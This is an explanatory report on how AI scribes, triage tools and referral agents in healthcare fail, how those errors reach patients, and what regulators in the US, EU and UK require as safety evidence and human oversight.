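# Safety assurance and human oversight of AI that manages clinical records, triage and care coordination

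## What these systems do and how their errors reach patients

Hospitals, clinics and insurers now use artificial intelligence for a good deal of the paperwork and sorting around medical care. It drafts consultation notes, ranks patients by how soon someone should see them, and handles the messages, referrals and appointments that move patients between services. Much of this work counts as administrative, but clinicians act on it. They prescribe from the record, see patients in queue order, and assume that the referrals they sent have arrived.

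Assurance means justified confidence, backed by evidence that others can inspect, that such a system is safe enough for a stated use. A system's intended use is the developer's statement of what it is for, who uses it and on which patients. Good performance in a quiet clinic with one patient in the room does not justify confidence that the system is safe for a family meeting with an interpreter. Human oversight is one source of assurance, and its value depends heavily on what the person checking sees and when.

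### Records, triage and care coordination

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note or letter. NHS England's *AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* describes products that record the conversation in the background and turn it into text for review after the visit. If a man sees a doctor about a cough, for example, a draft covering his symptoms, the examination and the plan is ready by the time he leaves. Related tools condense the existing record for a discharge summary or for the nurse on the next shift.

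The notes are written by a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It can turn a transcript into a fluent clinical note, but the likely words are not always true. Xu (2026) points out in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of the technology, that without outside evidence and checks these models can produce statements that are plausible but wrong.

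Triage is sorting patients by how urgently they need care. RAND's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS* describes triage at first contact, when the patient's own account helps clinicians decide whom to see first and where each person should go. A new tool in the NHS App, the English health service's app for patients, asks about symptoms and adapts its questions to the answers. According to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*, it then either directs the patient to a service (a GP, a pharmacy, A&E) or gives clinicians the information they need to prioritise. In hospitals, the sorting often runs in the background. KCUR's *Doctors are embracing AI in Kansas City hospitals* reports that the University of Kansas Health System uses models that scan medical records for early signs of sepsis, a fast-moving and sometimes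 fatal reaction to infection. Predictive models like these produce a score or an alert, unlike language models, which produce prose.

Care coordination is the work of passing patients between people and services, through tasks such as referrals, discharge, follow-up, messages and scheduling. Assort Health (2026), which sells software for this work, describes a product that reads an incoming referral, checks the patient's eligibility, phones the patient, books the appointment in the clinic's record system and routes anything that needs clinical judgement to staff. Such software is an agent, meaning it carries out steps in other software instead of only producing text.

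### How widely hospitals and doctors use them

The fullest count of AI use in hospitals comes from the US. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers that 2,203 hospitals gave between April and October 2025. Of these hospitals, 81% used AI of some kind and 77% used generative AI, the kind that writes text.

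| Function | Use | Share of US hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Ambient scribes | 73% |
| Records | Discharge summaries for patients | 34% |
| Records | Chart summaries for nursing handoff | 33% |
| Records | Chart summaries for transfers of care | 26% |
| Triage and risk | Predicting inpatients' risks | 70% |
| Triage and risk | Finding high-risk outpatients for follow-up | 59% |
| Coordination | Scheduling | 53% |
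| Coordination | Messages to patients through the online portal | 42% |

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), by the same researchers, had found generative AI in only 31.5% of hospitals a year before. The two figures may not be directly comparable, since the earlier paper's title restricts it to AI integrated with the electronic record. The 2025 share for integrated generative AI is 61%, still nearly double the earlier figure.

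These surveys count a hospital as a user even if only some of its doctors ever open the tool. Becker's Hospital Review's *Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned* reports that scribe adoption at Stanford Health Care reached 48%, when executives had expected 30% at that stage. Surveys of individual doctors also give lower numbers for particular tasks. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). It found that 72% had at least one AI application in their practice, but only 28% used AI for visit notes, charts or billing codes, and 19% for draft replies to patients. The survey's headline figure of 81% combines use with awareness. *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains* (Hughes, 2026) reports that a survey by Doximity, itself a vendor, found more than 65% of physicians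 using AI daily or weekly.

British use was lower in August 2025, when 14% of 1,003 GPs surveyed used an ambient scribe and another 39% meant to start soon (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026, *Ambient AI in primary care*). The respondents volunteered through an online doctors' network, so they are probably keener on digital tools than most GPs. In England, the government announced the NHS App triage tool in early July 2026, and it should reach over 200,000 patients within a year and every app user by April 2028. The supporting evidence is thin so far. The government says a trial at one Sussex practice cut phone queues by 29%, but nobody had independently published that figure when Stan (2026) reported it in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul*. Shorter queues also wouldn't show whether the tool sent people to the right place.

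### Drafting, recommending and acting

How much checking a tool needs depends heavily on what happens between its output and the patient.

Some tools write drafts that a person must approve before they are used. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account from the Cleveland Clinic, describes scribes that write a note for the clinician to review, edit and sign. Safety then depends on how carefully the clinician reads, how much time she has, and whether she remembers what the patient said. KCUR reports that at Saint Luke's Hospital in Kansas City, a second AI agent checks each summary before humans sign off. This may well catch errors, though two similar models can miss the same ones.

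Other tools make recommendations, and a person decides whether to act on them. A nurse who gets a sepsis warning checks that patient, but she gets no warning about a patient the model missed. Reviewing alerts one by one will therefore find false alarms but not missed cases. Finding the missed cases requires running the tool on a whole group of patients whose outcomes are known. The NHS App tool leaves the decision to a clinician when it passes information to one, but when it sends a patient directly to a pharmacy, the patient may be the only person able to question the advice.

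Other tools take actions themselves. Amazon announced in November 2026 that its Connect Health agents can manage incoming patient calls on their own, including bookings and requests for repeat prescriptions (Kayser, 2026, *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*). The company says that the agents give no clinical advice and transfer urgent calls to staff. That rule only works if the agent recognises urgency. For example, a caller who wants an inhaler refill may mention that she has used it nine times since breakfast, which turns a clerical call into a triage decision. Live experience is also narrower than the announcement. At Temple Health in Philadelphia, the system has confirmed callers' identity on thousands of calls a week since June, but prescriptions are among the capabilities still to come.

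When an AI tool acts directly, nobody reads its output first, so the controls have to be limits on what the agent may do, fixed rules for handing over to a person, and an audit trail of what it saw, produced and did. Xu proposes stricter checks for steps that are harder to undo. Looking up a clinic's opening hours needs little checking, while a step that is hard to reverse should trigger extra checks or a human confirmation. Xu also warns that small errors compound over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes ten steps without error only about 82% of the time.

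### The errors that matter

A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is a statement in an AI draft that the source does not support. An omission is clinically relevant information in the source that the draft leaves out. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a review of hospital technology, lists both as known faults of AI-written notes. The Samuel U. Rodgers Health Center in Kansas City asks its clinicians to look for invented symptoms, misread doses and missing context before they approve a note. Omissions are harder to spot than fabrications because nothing on the screen prompts the reader to recall what is missing.

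Of the 141 doctors using scribes in the survey by Blease and colleagues, 32% said errors occurred often or always, and 20 rated the errors they saw as significant to critical. Respondents thought the risk was highest in consultations with several people in the room, with complicated histories, or with patients whose first language was not English. Their answers are recollections that nobody checked against recordings, and they don't include errors the doctors missed.

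A wrong-patient error puts accurate information about one patient in another's record, or sends a message to the wrong person. It harms two people, since the entry is false in one chart and missing from the other. Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than the case warrants, and over-triage means rating the patient as more urgent. Over-triage takes a slot from someone else, even if it seems harmless for the patient concerned.

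The characteristic failure in care coordination is a follow-up that never gets booked. For example, a scan shows a small lump in the lung and the report advises another scan in three months, but no appointment is made. The records contain no false statements, and the patient, hearing nothing, assumes the result was good. Clinics also lose referrals without AI, and Assort Health markets its product on the claim that manual referrals sit untouched for days, so the fair comparison for an agent is the existing process, including the referrals it loses.

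### Counting misses and false alarms

Three statistics describe how well a tool sorts patients. Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent patients the tool flags. Specificity is the share of non-urgent patients it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are urgent.

Take 1,000 people who contact a GP practice, 20 of whom need urgent care, and a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 18 of the 20 and misses 2, who suffer under-triage. Of the other 980 it wrongly flags 98. Staff therefore face 116 flags, of which 18 are real, and the positive predictive value is about 16%. In general, with $p$ as the share of patients who are truly urgent,

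$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

If the same tool is used in an emergency department where 200 of every 1,000 patients are urgent, its positive predictive value rises to 69%, but the number of urgent patients it misses also rises, from 2 to 20. A developer's accuracy figures from one setting can therefore be a poor guide to what staff will face in another, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they may not.

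### How one wrong line becomes a treatment

In an invented case, a 71-year-old woman with high blood pressure sees her GP about a painful knee. While he examines it, she mentions that her brother takes a blood thinner for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. The scribe's draft is accurate about the knee, but it lists "hypertension, atrial fibrillation" under past history, wrongly attributing her brother's condition to her.

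With four more patients waiting, the GP reads the part about the knee closely because that is what he is treating, then skims the history and signs. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook its errors, probably contributes, because the last fifty drafts were fine.

When he signs the draft, it becomes the record. In this practice the scribe also writes to the problem list, the standing summary of a patient's conditions that later clinicians look at first. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, a study from England, notes that integrated scribes can populate the electronic record and produce referral and discharge letters. In the other direction, notes at FMOL Health in Louisiana now pull in the patient's listed problems automatically, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Where a system both writes to the problem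 list and copies from it, the false diagnosis reappears in every new note and looks better supported each time.

A month later the GP refers her for a knee replacement. Software drafts the letter from her record and includes atrial fibrillation. He checks the letter against the record, and they agree. The practice has deleted the recording, the only thing that would have shown whether the record was correct.

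At the hospital, the nurse who assesses her before surgery sees a patient with atrial fibrillation who is not taking a blood thinner, which looks dangerous. A heart tracing comes back normal, but atrial fibrillation can come and go, so the tracing does not rule it out. Doctors would usually advise treatment given her age and blood pressure, and one prescribes a blood thinner. Six weeks later she is in the emergency department with a bleeding stomach ulcer.

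Everyone after the GP acted reasonably on the information they had. The error was easiest to stop when the GP signed, while he could still remember the conversation. After that, nobody asked the patient, who was the only person who knew she had never had the condition.

Clinicians were copying text between medical records long before AI. An intensive-care nurse in *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit* complained of doctors' notes with "too much copy and paste". More tools may now read or reuse the record. Richwine and colleagues asked hospitals about sixteen uses of AI, including discharge summaries, handoff summaries and billing codes. Hospitals with at least one of these uses had about nine. This count of tools does not measure how often errors pass from one to the next.

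### Who could have caught it

The software that wrote the referral letter would have passed one sort of test. Verification asks whether a system meets its specification, and this one had to reproduce the problem list faithfully, which it did. Validation asks whether the system meets the needs of its users, with the intended patients in the intended setting, and a letter that carries a false diagnosis to a surgeon does not. Local validation is the deployer's own version of that test, on its own patients and workflow, before anyone relies on the system. (NHS England's overview of scribes also speaks of "validation" when a clinician checks a draft after the visit. That check is human review, a different thing.)

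Several parties contributed to the outcome. The developer built a scribe that confused a brother with a patient. The deployer (the hospital, clinic or insurer that puts a system into use) let unconfirmed diagnoses go onto the problem list and decided how long to keep recordings. The clinician signed the note, and the patient knew the missing fact. The roles of developer and deployer often overlap, since about half of the AI-using hospitals in the survey by Richwine and colleagues reported tools they had developed themselves, most likely by adapting commercial models. Responsibility is also shared within hospitals. ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology-policy office, found in 2024 data that three-quarters of hospitals had more than one entity accountable for evaluating predictive AI.

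Outside the clinic, public regulators enforce the law, including device law where a tool counts as a medical device, and accreditors inspect health organisations against published standards. Garewal (2026) reports in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* that the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, launched a certification for responsible use of AI in June 2026. Most of the hospitals it might certify were already using the tools by then.

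## What regulators and accreditors require

In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, medical device law is the main way regulators can demand evidence about a tool before it reaches patients. It covers software only if the developer intends it for a medical purpose, so the same language model may need outside review in one product but not in another. The US also certifies electronic health record systems, and its certification programme briefly included AI requirements. The EU also has a general law on artificial intelligence, which mentions emergency triage.

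### The four American criteria

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US. In 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. As Covington, a law firm, sets out, the software must meet all four of these criteria:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements.
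- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, about a patient or in general.
- It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It lets her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

Developers judge for themselves whether a product qualifies, and FDA can disagree later. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how FDA reads the law. The agency reissued this guidance on 6 January to replace the 2022 version. Guidance is not binding in the way a statute is, but developers follow it because it indicates when FDA is likely to act.

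FDA's 2022 guidance seemed to require software to recommend a list of options, even if only one drug made sense for the patient. FDA now accepts a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate, but it hasn't defined how a developer should decide that. Two law firms, Cooley and Covington, disagree about the legal basis for the change. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* treats such software as potentially falling outside the device definition. Covington says that FDA has kept its old reading of the statute and has only promised enforcement discretion, which means it could regulate these tools but chooses not to. If Covington is right, FDA could reverse that choice without going back to Congress.

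FDA also changed how it treats urgent decisions. In 2022 it held that software for time-critical decisions failed the criterion on recommendations to professionals, and critics objected that the statute doesn't mention urgency there. FDA has now moved the point to the criterion on independent review, where the reasoning is easier to follow because a clinician who must act at once has little chance to examine the basis for the advice. Cooley reads the new text as applying the concern to both criteria, but little changes for developers because urgent tools remain devices either way. Cooley lists, among FDA's examples of devices, software whose recommendations need a response within a set time, for example 24 hours. That is the closest FDA comes to a threshold, and Covington complains that the agency still hasn't said which decisions count as time-critical.

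FDA is worried here about automation bias. Cooley points out that the agency supports this concern with a single 2004 journal article published by an aerospace institute. Cooley advises software companies, which would gain from lighter rules, but its criticism is fair because one old paper from another industry is weak evidence for a rule about doctors.

### A scribe, a triage score and a referral agent

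An AI scribe that only writes down what the doctor and patient said may not need to be assessed against the four criteria. According to Covington, FDA has previously signalled that software that helps with clinical documentation can count as administrative support, which is not a device.

The position changes when the scribe adds something of its own. If a doctor describes a cough and a fever, and the draft plan proposes an antibiotic that nobody mentioned, the scribe is making a recommendation, and the doctor must be able to see what it is based on. The new guidance gives a similar example, in which software takes a radiologist's findings and drafts a summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation. FDA may choose not to regulate such a tool if a health professional stays in the loop, the software does not analyse the image itself, and the recommendation rests on "well-understood and accepted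 sources" such as clinical guidelines. By analogy, the antibiotic suggestion might escape regulation if the draft cited a guideline. Covington thinks it is still unclear how FDA views the full range of documentation tools.

These rules would have done little to protect the woman with the sore knee. Her AI scribe made no recommendations, and if it counts as administrative software, its developer never had to tell FDA how often it mistook a relative's illness for the patient's. FDA classifies tools by what their developers intend them to do, but the harm in her case came from what later clinicians did with the record.

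A sepsis alert fails the criterion on independent review because a nurse has to respond to it within hours. A score that sets the order of patients in an emergency department fails it too. Both are therefore devices, even if they use only data already in the chart. A version that reads the signal from a heart monitor would also fail the criterion on images and signals.

A score that identifies high-risk outpatients for a phone call next month has a better chance of exemption. According to Cooley, FDA's examples of risk scores it will exempt now include one that estimates the risk of a cardiovascular event from test results, lifestyle and demographic information. However, FDA also wants recommendations to rest on accepted sources, and many hospital models are trained on the hospital's own past records. Covington finds nothing in the guidance about novel data or proprietary algorithms. That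 leaves a large area uncertain, since more than half of US hospitals already use AI to identify high-risk outpatients.

Cooley also reports that FDA's examples of devices include software that lacks verification and validation. An untested tool therefore formally loses the exemption, but in practice the developer decides whether its own testing was good enough, and nobody outside checks before launch.

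A referral agent does both administrative and clinical work. The statute excludes administrative work, such as keeping an appointment schedule, from device law, but deciding which referrals can wait is a clinical judgement. An agent that acts on its own judgement fits badly with the decision-support exemption, because that exemption assumes a health professional who receives a recommendation and can review the basis for it. No professional fills that role if the agent gives a patient with rectal bleeding an appointment in ten weeks and no clinician reads the referral.

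Developers can avoid the problem by describing the product as scheduling software and sending clinical questions to staff, as Assort Health and Amazon do, but the agent still has to recognise those questions. The guidance doesn't help much with this. Covington says FDA has not explained how it treats products such as AI-generated referral letters and prescription renewals. It also says the document contains nothing specific to AI, although FDA announced it as focused on AI.

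The exemption covers only advice to professionals, so tools that advise patients directly can't use it. FDA says its existing digital health policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. Under those policies, FDA does not regulate some symptom checkers but treats other patient software as a device, and Covington says the boundary needs clarifying. Early drafts of the decision-support guidance proposed leniency for some patient-facing tools, but FDA dropped the proposal in 2022 and did not restore it in 2026. FDA planned to revise its separate policy on mobile medical apps during the 2026 fiscal year.

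When a tool is a medical device, the FDA usually clears it by comparing it with a similar product already on the market. The developer must document its software testing and show that the tool performs well enough for its intended use, but seldom has to run a trial showing that patients do better.

### The model card and its removal

Much of the AI that escapes FDA review sits inside electronic health record systems. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), known for a time as ASTP, had some influence there through the certification programme it runs for these systems. Developers join voluntarily, but providers must use certified systems to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims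 Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that 99% of hospitals had a certified system in 2024.

ONC regulated AI through its health IT certification programme, using a rule called HTI-1. Developers had to comply from 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*. The duties applied to predictive tools that a developer supplied as part of certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). They therefore mostly did not cover models that hospitals built for themselves.

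For each predictive tool, the developer had to give users 31 pieces of information, officially "source attributes" and informally a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the change, describes the contents:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and population, with known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it, and how well it performed
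- how the developer would maintain and monitor it.

HTI-1 also required developers to apply risk management, which meant analysing and reducing risks such as unreliable or unfair predictions. The card set no minimum performance standard, so a weak sepsis model could stay in a certified product as long as its developer disclosed the required information. But a children's hospital could read that the developer had trained and tested the model only on adults, and decide not to switch it on.

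ONC's HTI-5 rule, published in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026 and effective on 28 December, removes both duties. National Law Review lists the deleted provisions: the source attributes, users' ability to see and modify them, the risk-management duties, and the developer's obligation to keep all this up to date. Two less noticed changes also reduce the evidence available. Developers no longer submit plans for testing their products in real use, and they report results only for certain data connections between programs. They also now attest that they have met the design safety requirement instead of reporting final usability tests.

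Officials defend the rule mostly in general terms. In the text of the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues that with fewer requirements to meet, developers "will have more time to support providers’ specific technological needs", and it expects lower barriers to bring more competition and choice. Nonalgorithmic reports three reasons for the model card change: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. When ONC first proposed the change, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*.

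TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements as they were, and counts more than 6,400 public comments on the proposal as a whole. Hospital and clinician commenters objected that without standard disclosures the burden of vetting AI falls on health-care providers, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). Nonalgorithmic says that a large majority of comments on the model card opposed its removal, and that some argued that the people who needed it were a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams.

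This last objection seems right. A doctor may benefit from a model card without ever opening it, if a hospital committee has used it to reject a bad tool. According to National Law Review, the claim that clinical users did not engage with the cards came from developers, who had to produce them. It would be more useful to know how often hospital committees used the cards to refuse or restrict a tool.

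ONC did respond to a broader complaint about cost, though its response does not give hospitals validation results for products such as sepsis models. Commenters had warned that providers would have to check products themselves and that developers might charge extra for functions that certification once guaranteed. Legal 500 quotes ONC's reply that customers probably pay for these functions already and that separate prices would at least make the cost visible. ONC also assumes that developers will put their savings into innovation rather than lower prices.

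Other regulators cover only some safety problems, which weakens the argument that safety belongs to them. FDA does not review decision-support tools that meet its four exemption criteria. The nondiscrimination rule requires organisations that receive federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by the decision tools they use. It would do little about a tool that missed sepsis equally often in every group. Clinicians may still get some of the lost information, because software that relies on the FDA exemption must let them see the basis for its advice. But that duty covers only recommendations to clinicians, and developers judge their own compliance.

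Hospitals can ask for the same information by contract. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into purchase agreements, ask for them again with every update, and record the alerts and outputs that staff override. A large hospital group can probably insist on these terms, but a rural clinic buying a standard package may not be able to. Legal 500 reports that ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, though the agency has not committed to new disclosure duties.

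Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, is running a pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports figures from records that a campaign group obtained through a lawsuit. In the first three months, the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the software had not. They weren't necessarily right each time, and they may have had extra documents, but without a count of reversals a purchaser could not have known how much difference the human review made.

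### Accreditation and voluntary standards

The Joint Commission's certification is voluntary and covers how responsibly a hospital manages AI, not the individual products it uses. A hospital could therefore be certified while using an AI scribe whose error rate nobody has measured, although one that took certification seriously would probably want to know that rate.

The Joint Commission developed its approach with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an association of health systems, technology companies and others. Their joint guidance of September 2025 set out seven elements of responsible use:

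1. policies and a governance structure for AI
2. privacy, and openness with patients
3. data security
4. continuing checks on quality
5. voluntary, confidential reporting of safety events
6. assessment of risk and bias
7. training for staff.

CHAI's playbooks give practical instructions for applying these headings. With only a heading such as "continuing checks on quality", a hospital has to work out who samples scribe notes, how many to sample, and what happens when the error rate rises. The instructions matter most to hospitals without a data-science team. CHAI also publishes a model card template, which a hospital could attach to a contract now that the federal version is being withdrawn.

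These documents have two weaknesses as a source of assurance. First, hospitals that volunteer for certification probably already have good governance, so comparing them with other hospitals would show little about the effect of certification itself. Second, CHAI's members include companies that sell the tools. Their technical knowledge is useful, but a standard they help write may leave out tests that their own products would fail.

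### The European Union

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) apply to uses the Act classes as high-risk. A medical tool can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" and AI that ranks emergency calls or decides the order in which ambulances go out. A score that orders patients in an emergency department is clearly covered, but a tool that sorts routine requests to a GP practice may not be, because of the word "emergency". The list also includes AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health services, but not ordinary scribes or appointment agents.

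AI is also high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an independent body to assess it. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, this depends largely on Rule 11. Software that gives information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and is class IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must examine the developer's evidence, which includes a clinical evaluation. Most triage software falls under this rule, as would a scribe that suggested diagnoses. A scribe that only transcribes would not normally be a device. Whether one that summarises is a device depends on what its developer says the summary is for.

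The Act exempts listed uses that pose no significant risk, for example because the AI performs a narrow procedural task. Triage developers will struggle to use this exemption because it excludes systems that profile people, and EU data law defines profiling to include automated evaluation of a person's health.

The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, document its design and make it suitably accurate. The system must log events automatically so that someone can later reconstruct what happened. If the system has a listed use but isn't also a device, the developer generally assesses its own compliance without an outside body.

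Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. This is more specific than anything in American law, but it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch in practice. An emergency nurse with an override button and training in automation bias may still accept a wrong score during a busy night shift.

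Hospitals have duties of their own as deployers:

- They must follow the instructions for use, and give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it.
- Where they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative.
- They must monitor the system, and stop using it and tell the developer if it appears to pose a risk.
- They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
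- For a listed use such as emergency triage, they must tell patients that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. Public hospitals, and private ones that provide public services, must also assess its effect on people's rights before first use.

Some important errors may go unnoticed for more than six months. For example, if an agent loses a referral for a lung scan, the patient may not learn of it for a year.

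These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product. An emergency triage score can fall into both groups, because it is listed in Annex III and device law may require a notified body to assess it. Its developer would be safer preparing for the earlier date. For an inpatient sepsis alert that is high-risk only as a medical device, the August 2028 date applies. Tools already on the market by the relevant date generally become subject to the duties only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.

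Device law applies in full in the meantime, but it may change too. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying it in a way that would put much medical software in a lower risk class than Rule 11 does now. The proposal would also move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act. The high-risk duties would then no longer apply to them directly, and the Commission would have to introduce equivalent requirements through device law. Supporters argue that developers would otherwise have to prove similar things twice. Hospitals could end up using some tools that no longer have either an outside assessor or AI-specific duties. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to the change.

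A smaller duty applies even to agents that are not on the high-risk list. Developers must design AI that talks to people so that those people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. An agent that phones a patient about a referral must therefore say that it is an AI. This is useful to the patient, but it does not show how often the agent gets bookings wrong.

### The United Kingdom

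Britain has no general AI law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies device regulations from 2002 that are based on older EU rules. Great Britain also accepts devices with the EU's CE mark.

Whether a scribe is a medical device depends on its intended purpose, which the MHRA judges from the developer's claims, including those in labels, instructions and advertising. A product that only turns speech into text is not a device. In its guidance on scribes, NHS England says that summarising with generative AI is likely to make a product a medical device, and it expects such products to have at least class I status. The reasoning is that a program that chooses which of a patient's complaints to include in a letter can leave out an important one.

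This is stricter than the usual American position, but class I products get little outside scrutiny. The developer compiles technical documentation, evaluates the clinical evidence, declares that its product complies and registers it with the MHRA. No independent body examines the file first. Many triage tools have also reached the British market as class I. In 2022 the government said it would reclassify medical software according to risk, which would send more of it to outside assessors, but it has not yet done so.

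Two NHS standards require a hazard log and a safety case, which medical device law does not require. DCB0129 applies to the developer and DCB0160 to the deploying organisation. Both cover health software whether or not it is a medical device, so they also apply to an AI agent that handles appointments.

Since 2024, the MHRA has used a regulatory sandbox called the AI Airlock to find out where its rules fit AI badly. Developers work through problems with the regulator under supervision, but taking part doesn't give a product approval. The pilot examined how generative tools fabricate statements, how some models give results that clinicians cannot interpret, and how performance can drift after a product goes on sale. One product in the pilot, from Philips, drafts the concluding summary of a radiology report from the radiologist's findings.

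That product is similar to a scribe, and it shows why ordinary device testing is hard to apply. A blood-glucose meter can be checked against a correct reading, but two good radiologists may summarise the same findings differently, so a tester first has to decide which differences are errors and which errors could hurt someone. A second group of products, chosen in 2025, included AI note-taking. The Airlock is useful for working out what evidence the MHRA should ask for, but it includes only a handful of products in each round, so it can't show how safe scribes are in general.

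In September 2025 the MHRA also set up the National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, led by Alastair Denniston, an ophthalmologist who studies medical AI. The commission sought evidence on how to modernise the rules, how to keep patients safe as products change after approval, and how to divide responsibility among regulators, companies, health organisations and individual clinicians. The division of responsibility directly affects the GP who signed the false diagnosis, since current device rules place most duties on the manufacturer. The commission is advisory, so its recommendations are not binding unless the MHRA or Parliament acts on them.

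### Evidence demanded for each function

The table gives the usual position in December 2026. A developer's claims about its product can move a tool from one cell to another.

| Function | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe that only transcribes | No federal evidence before use | No device evidence; not a high-risk use | No device evidence; NHS hazard log and safety case |
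| Scribe that summarises | Usually none; unclear if it adds recommendations | Depends on intended purpose; clinical evaluation if a device | Likely at least class I: technical file and clinical evaluation, self-declared; NHS hazard log and safety case |
| Urgent triage score for clinicians | FDA review of testing and performance | Clinical evaluation, usually with a notified body; AI Act duties on oversight and logs from December 2027 | Clinical evaluation; outside assessor only above class I; NHS hazard log and safety case |
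| Non-urgent risk score for clinicians | None if it meets the four criteria; model card duty ends 28 December 2026 | Clinical evaluation, usually with a notified body; AI Act duties from August 2028 | As for urgent scores |
| Triage tool for patients | No decision-support exemption; FDA's other software policies decide | As for clinicians' scores; the AI Act date depends on whether the triage is for emergencies | As for clinicians' scores |
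| Referral or booking agent | None if purely administrative; unclear if it judges urgency | Must identify itself as AI; device evidence if it judges urgency for a medical purpose | NHS hazard log and safety case; device evidence if it judges urgency for a medical purpose |

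## Hazard analysis and safety cases

Before a hospital starts using an AI scribe, a team can list the ways the scribe might fail and hurt someone, decide what would prevent each failure, and explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. This analysis needs no patients or test data, so it can cover failures that nobody has seen yet. But it depends on the team's reasoning, which can be wrong even when the team is confident.

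In England, two NHS standards require hazard analysis and a safety case even for software outside device law. On 29 July 2026, the MHRA placed some AI scribes outside device law if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) sets out this position for hospital leaders, replacing the stricter view in NHS England's earlier guidance. For those scribes, the two standards are now probably the main safety check before use.

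### The two English standards

The developer (under DCB0129) and the deployer (under DCB0160) must each keep a hazard log, a running list of the ways a system could harm patients, with a risk rating and controls for each hazard. They must each also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

A named Clinical Safety Officer, a clinician with training in digital safety, leads the work and may have to tell senior managers that a product isn't ready. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) puts the training at only 9 to 12 hours, much of it in online modules that officers work through alone.

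The developer assesses its product once and passes the findings to every customer. Each hospital then looks at how it will configure and use the product, and may need a new risk assessment, as NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains. For example, if the developer assumed that its AI scribe would only draft notes, a hospital that also lets the scribe update the allergy list creates a hazard the developer never considered.

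The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018, before hospitals had scribes built on large language models. NHS England accepts in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* that they do not deal adequately with AI. The agency held 11 focus groups in 2025, then a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026. It plans to publish a summary of the responses and a proposed approach before it revises the standards.

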